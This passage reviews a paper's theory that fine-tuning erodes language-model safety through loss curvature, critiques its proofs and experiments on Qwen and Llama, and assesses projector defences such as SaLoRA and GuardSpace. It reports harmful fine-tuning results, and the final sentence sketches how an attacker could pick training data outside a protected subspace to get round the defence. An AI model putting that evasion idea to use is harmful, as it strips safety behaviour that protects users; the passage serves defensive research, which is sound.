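The proof that sensitive movement grows as t² works if the starting gradient has no sensitive part. If it has a small sensitive part, the bound is useful only once the t² term exceeds the linear term. The proof of the t⁴ law has a more serious gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴, and for small t the error is larger. If both have a coefficient of 1, at t = 0.1 the gain is 0.0001 and the error is 0.001. In the two-parameter example, the safety loss is exactly quadratic, so the error term is zero and the law holds. In general, the proof needs a further assumption that keeps this error small.

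The Davis–Kahan theorem enters when Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions themselves to change during training. They assume that F changes by at most L times the distance the parameters have moved. The theorem then limits the change in the projector P to

2L × distance / gap,

where the gap separates the sensitive eigenvalues of F from the rest. This gap is unrelated to the gaps between a weight matrix's singular values.

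The distance is about proportional to t, so the rotation can reduce the guaranteed movement by some amount ρt². This correction is of the same order as the gain of (γ/2)t² and could cancel it, though Springer and colleagues call the correction minor. The argument holds only if ρ is less than γ/2. They state the weaker condition that ρ is less than γ, and they did not measure ρ or γ.

Other assumptions limit what the result says about real training:

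- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, with no momentum, random batches or adaptive optimiser such as AdamW.
- The result covers only a short period near the original model.
- In the main version, the original model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe answers. An appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition.
- The safety loss measures any change in the probabilities of those answers. A model that refused just as often in different words would also have a positive loss.

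### What the experiments show

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both rank-64 LoRA and full fine-tuning. A language model scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 5.

They first checked whether a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply, as the theory requires, but part of that fall was unavoidable. They estimated each matrix from 100 safe answers, and with one gradient per answer, such an estimate has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the true matrix is.

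They then calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, for each finished weight update, with ΔW flattened into a vector and compressed by a random projection. After full fine-tuning, the scores for harmful data, risky financial advice and bad medical advice were higher than those for harmless tasks. One set of 100 ordinary instructions, which earlier researchers had selected because it tended to weaken safety, did not have an unusually high score, although training on it raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70.

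The score grows with the square of the update's size, so some of the pattern could come from larger updates rather than more dangerous directions. The score also describes only the end of training. The experiments do not test whether sensitive movement grows as t², whether safety loss grows as t⁴, or whether curvature causes either.

With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions may make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide to a model trained with LoRA. LoRA also did not always make Llama more harmful. Its harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA on dialogue summaries or mathematics, practically the same as before. After the same LoRA training on risky financial advice, it scored 4.71, compared with 3.82 after full fine-tuning.

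The theory can in principle cover low-rank training, because its proof never uses the rank of the update and the parameters could be the entries of A and B instead of those of W. But the three premises would then have to hold for A and B, whose gradient and curvature differ from those of the full weights. Springer and colleagues did not show that the premises hold in this case, so their result does not establish that LoRA damages safety or that a low rank prevents such damage.

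### The defenders' best reply

The theorem applies to training that can follow the curvature. A projector applied at every training step removes all movement in the blocked directions, including movement caused by curvature. In the two-parameter example, removing the y component from every step keeps y at zero, so the t⁴ growth never starts.

Springer and colleagues anticipate this and argue that the sensitive directions rotate during training, so a fixed projector no longer matches them. This is a strong objection to SaLoRA, whose projector protects certain output directions of the original model. Updates to earlier layers can still change a matrix's inputs, and therefore its protected outputs.

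The objection is weaker against GuardSpace. If its projectors are exact and cover every updated matrix, the sampled prompts produce the same activations at every layer, however long training lasts and however curved the loss is. The projectors therefore stay correct for those prompts, and the model's prediction at the end of each one doesn't change.

Approximate projectors also seem to work over ordinary training lengths. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for ten epochs, its attack success rate stayed near its original level with the projector but passed 20% after about seven epochs without it. On 180 harmful prompts, the activations of a model trained with GuardSpace moved by an average of 1.74 units, compared with 9.71 for plain LoRA. Earlier measurements linked this kind of drift to changes in the refusal direction.

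The model's safety on requests outside the sample depends on how well the protected subspace generalises. Zhang and colleagues built a projector from toxic prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested the fine-tuned model on prompts about disability. With the projector, 0.59% of answers were harmful, the same as before fine-tuning, while plain LoRA raised the share to 34.41%. The projector protected less well on HEx-PHI, a broader set of harmful requests, where the share rose from 15.2% to 18.8%. An attacker could look for training examples whose activations lie largely outside the protected subspace, and the projector would do little to limit what the model learned from them.
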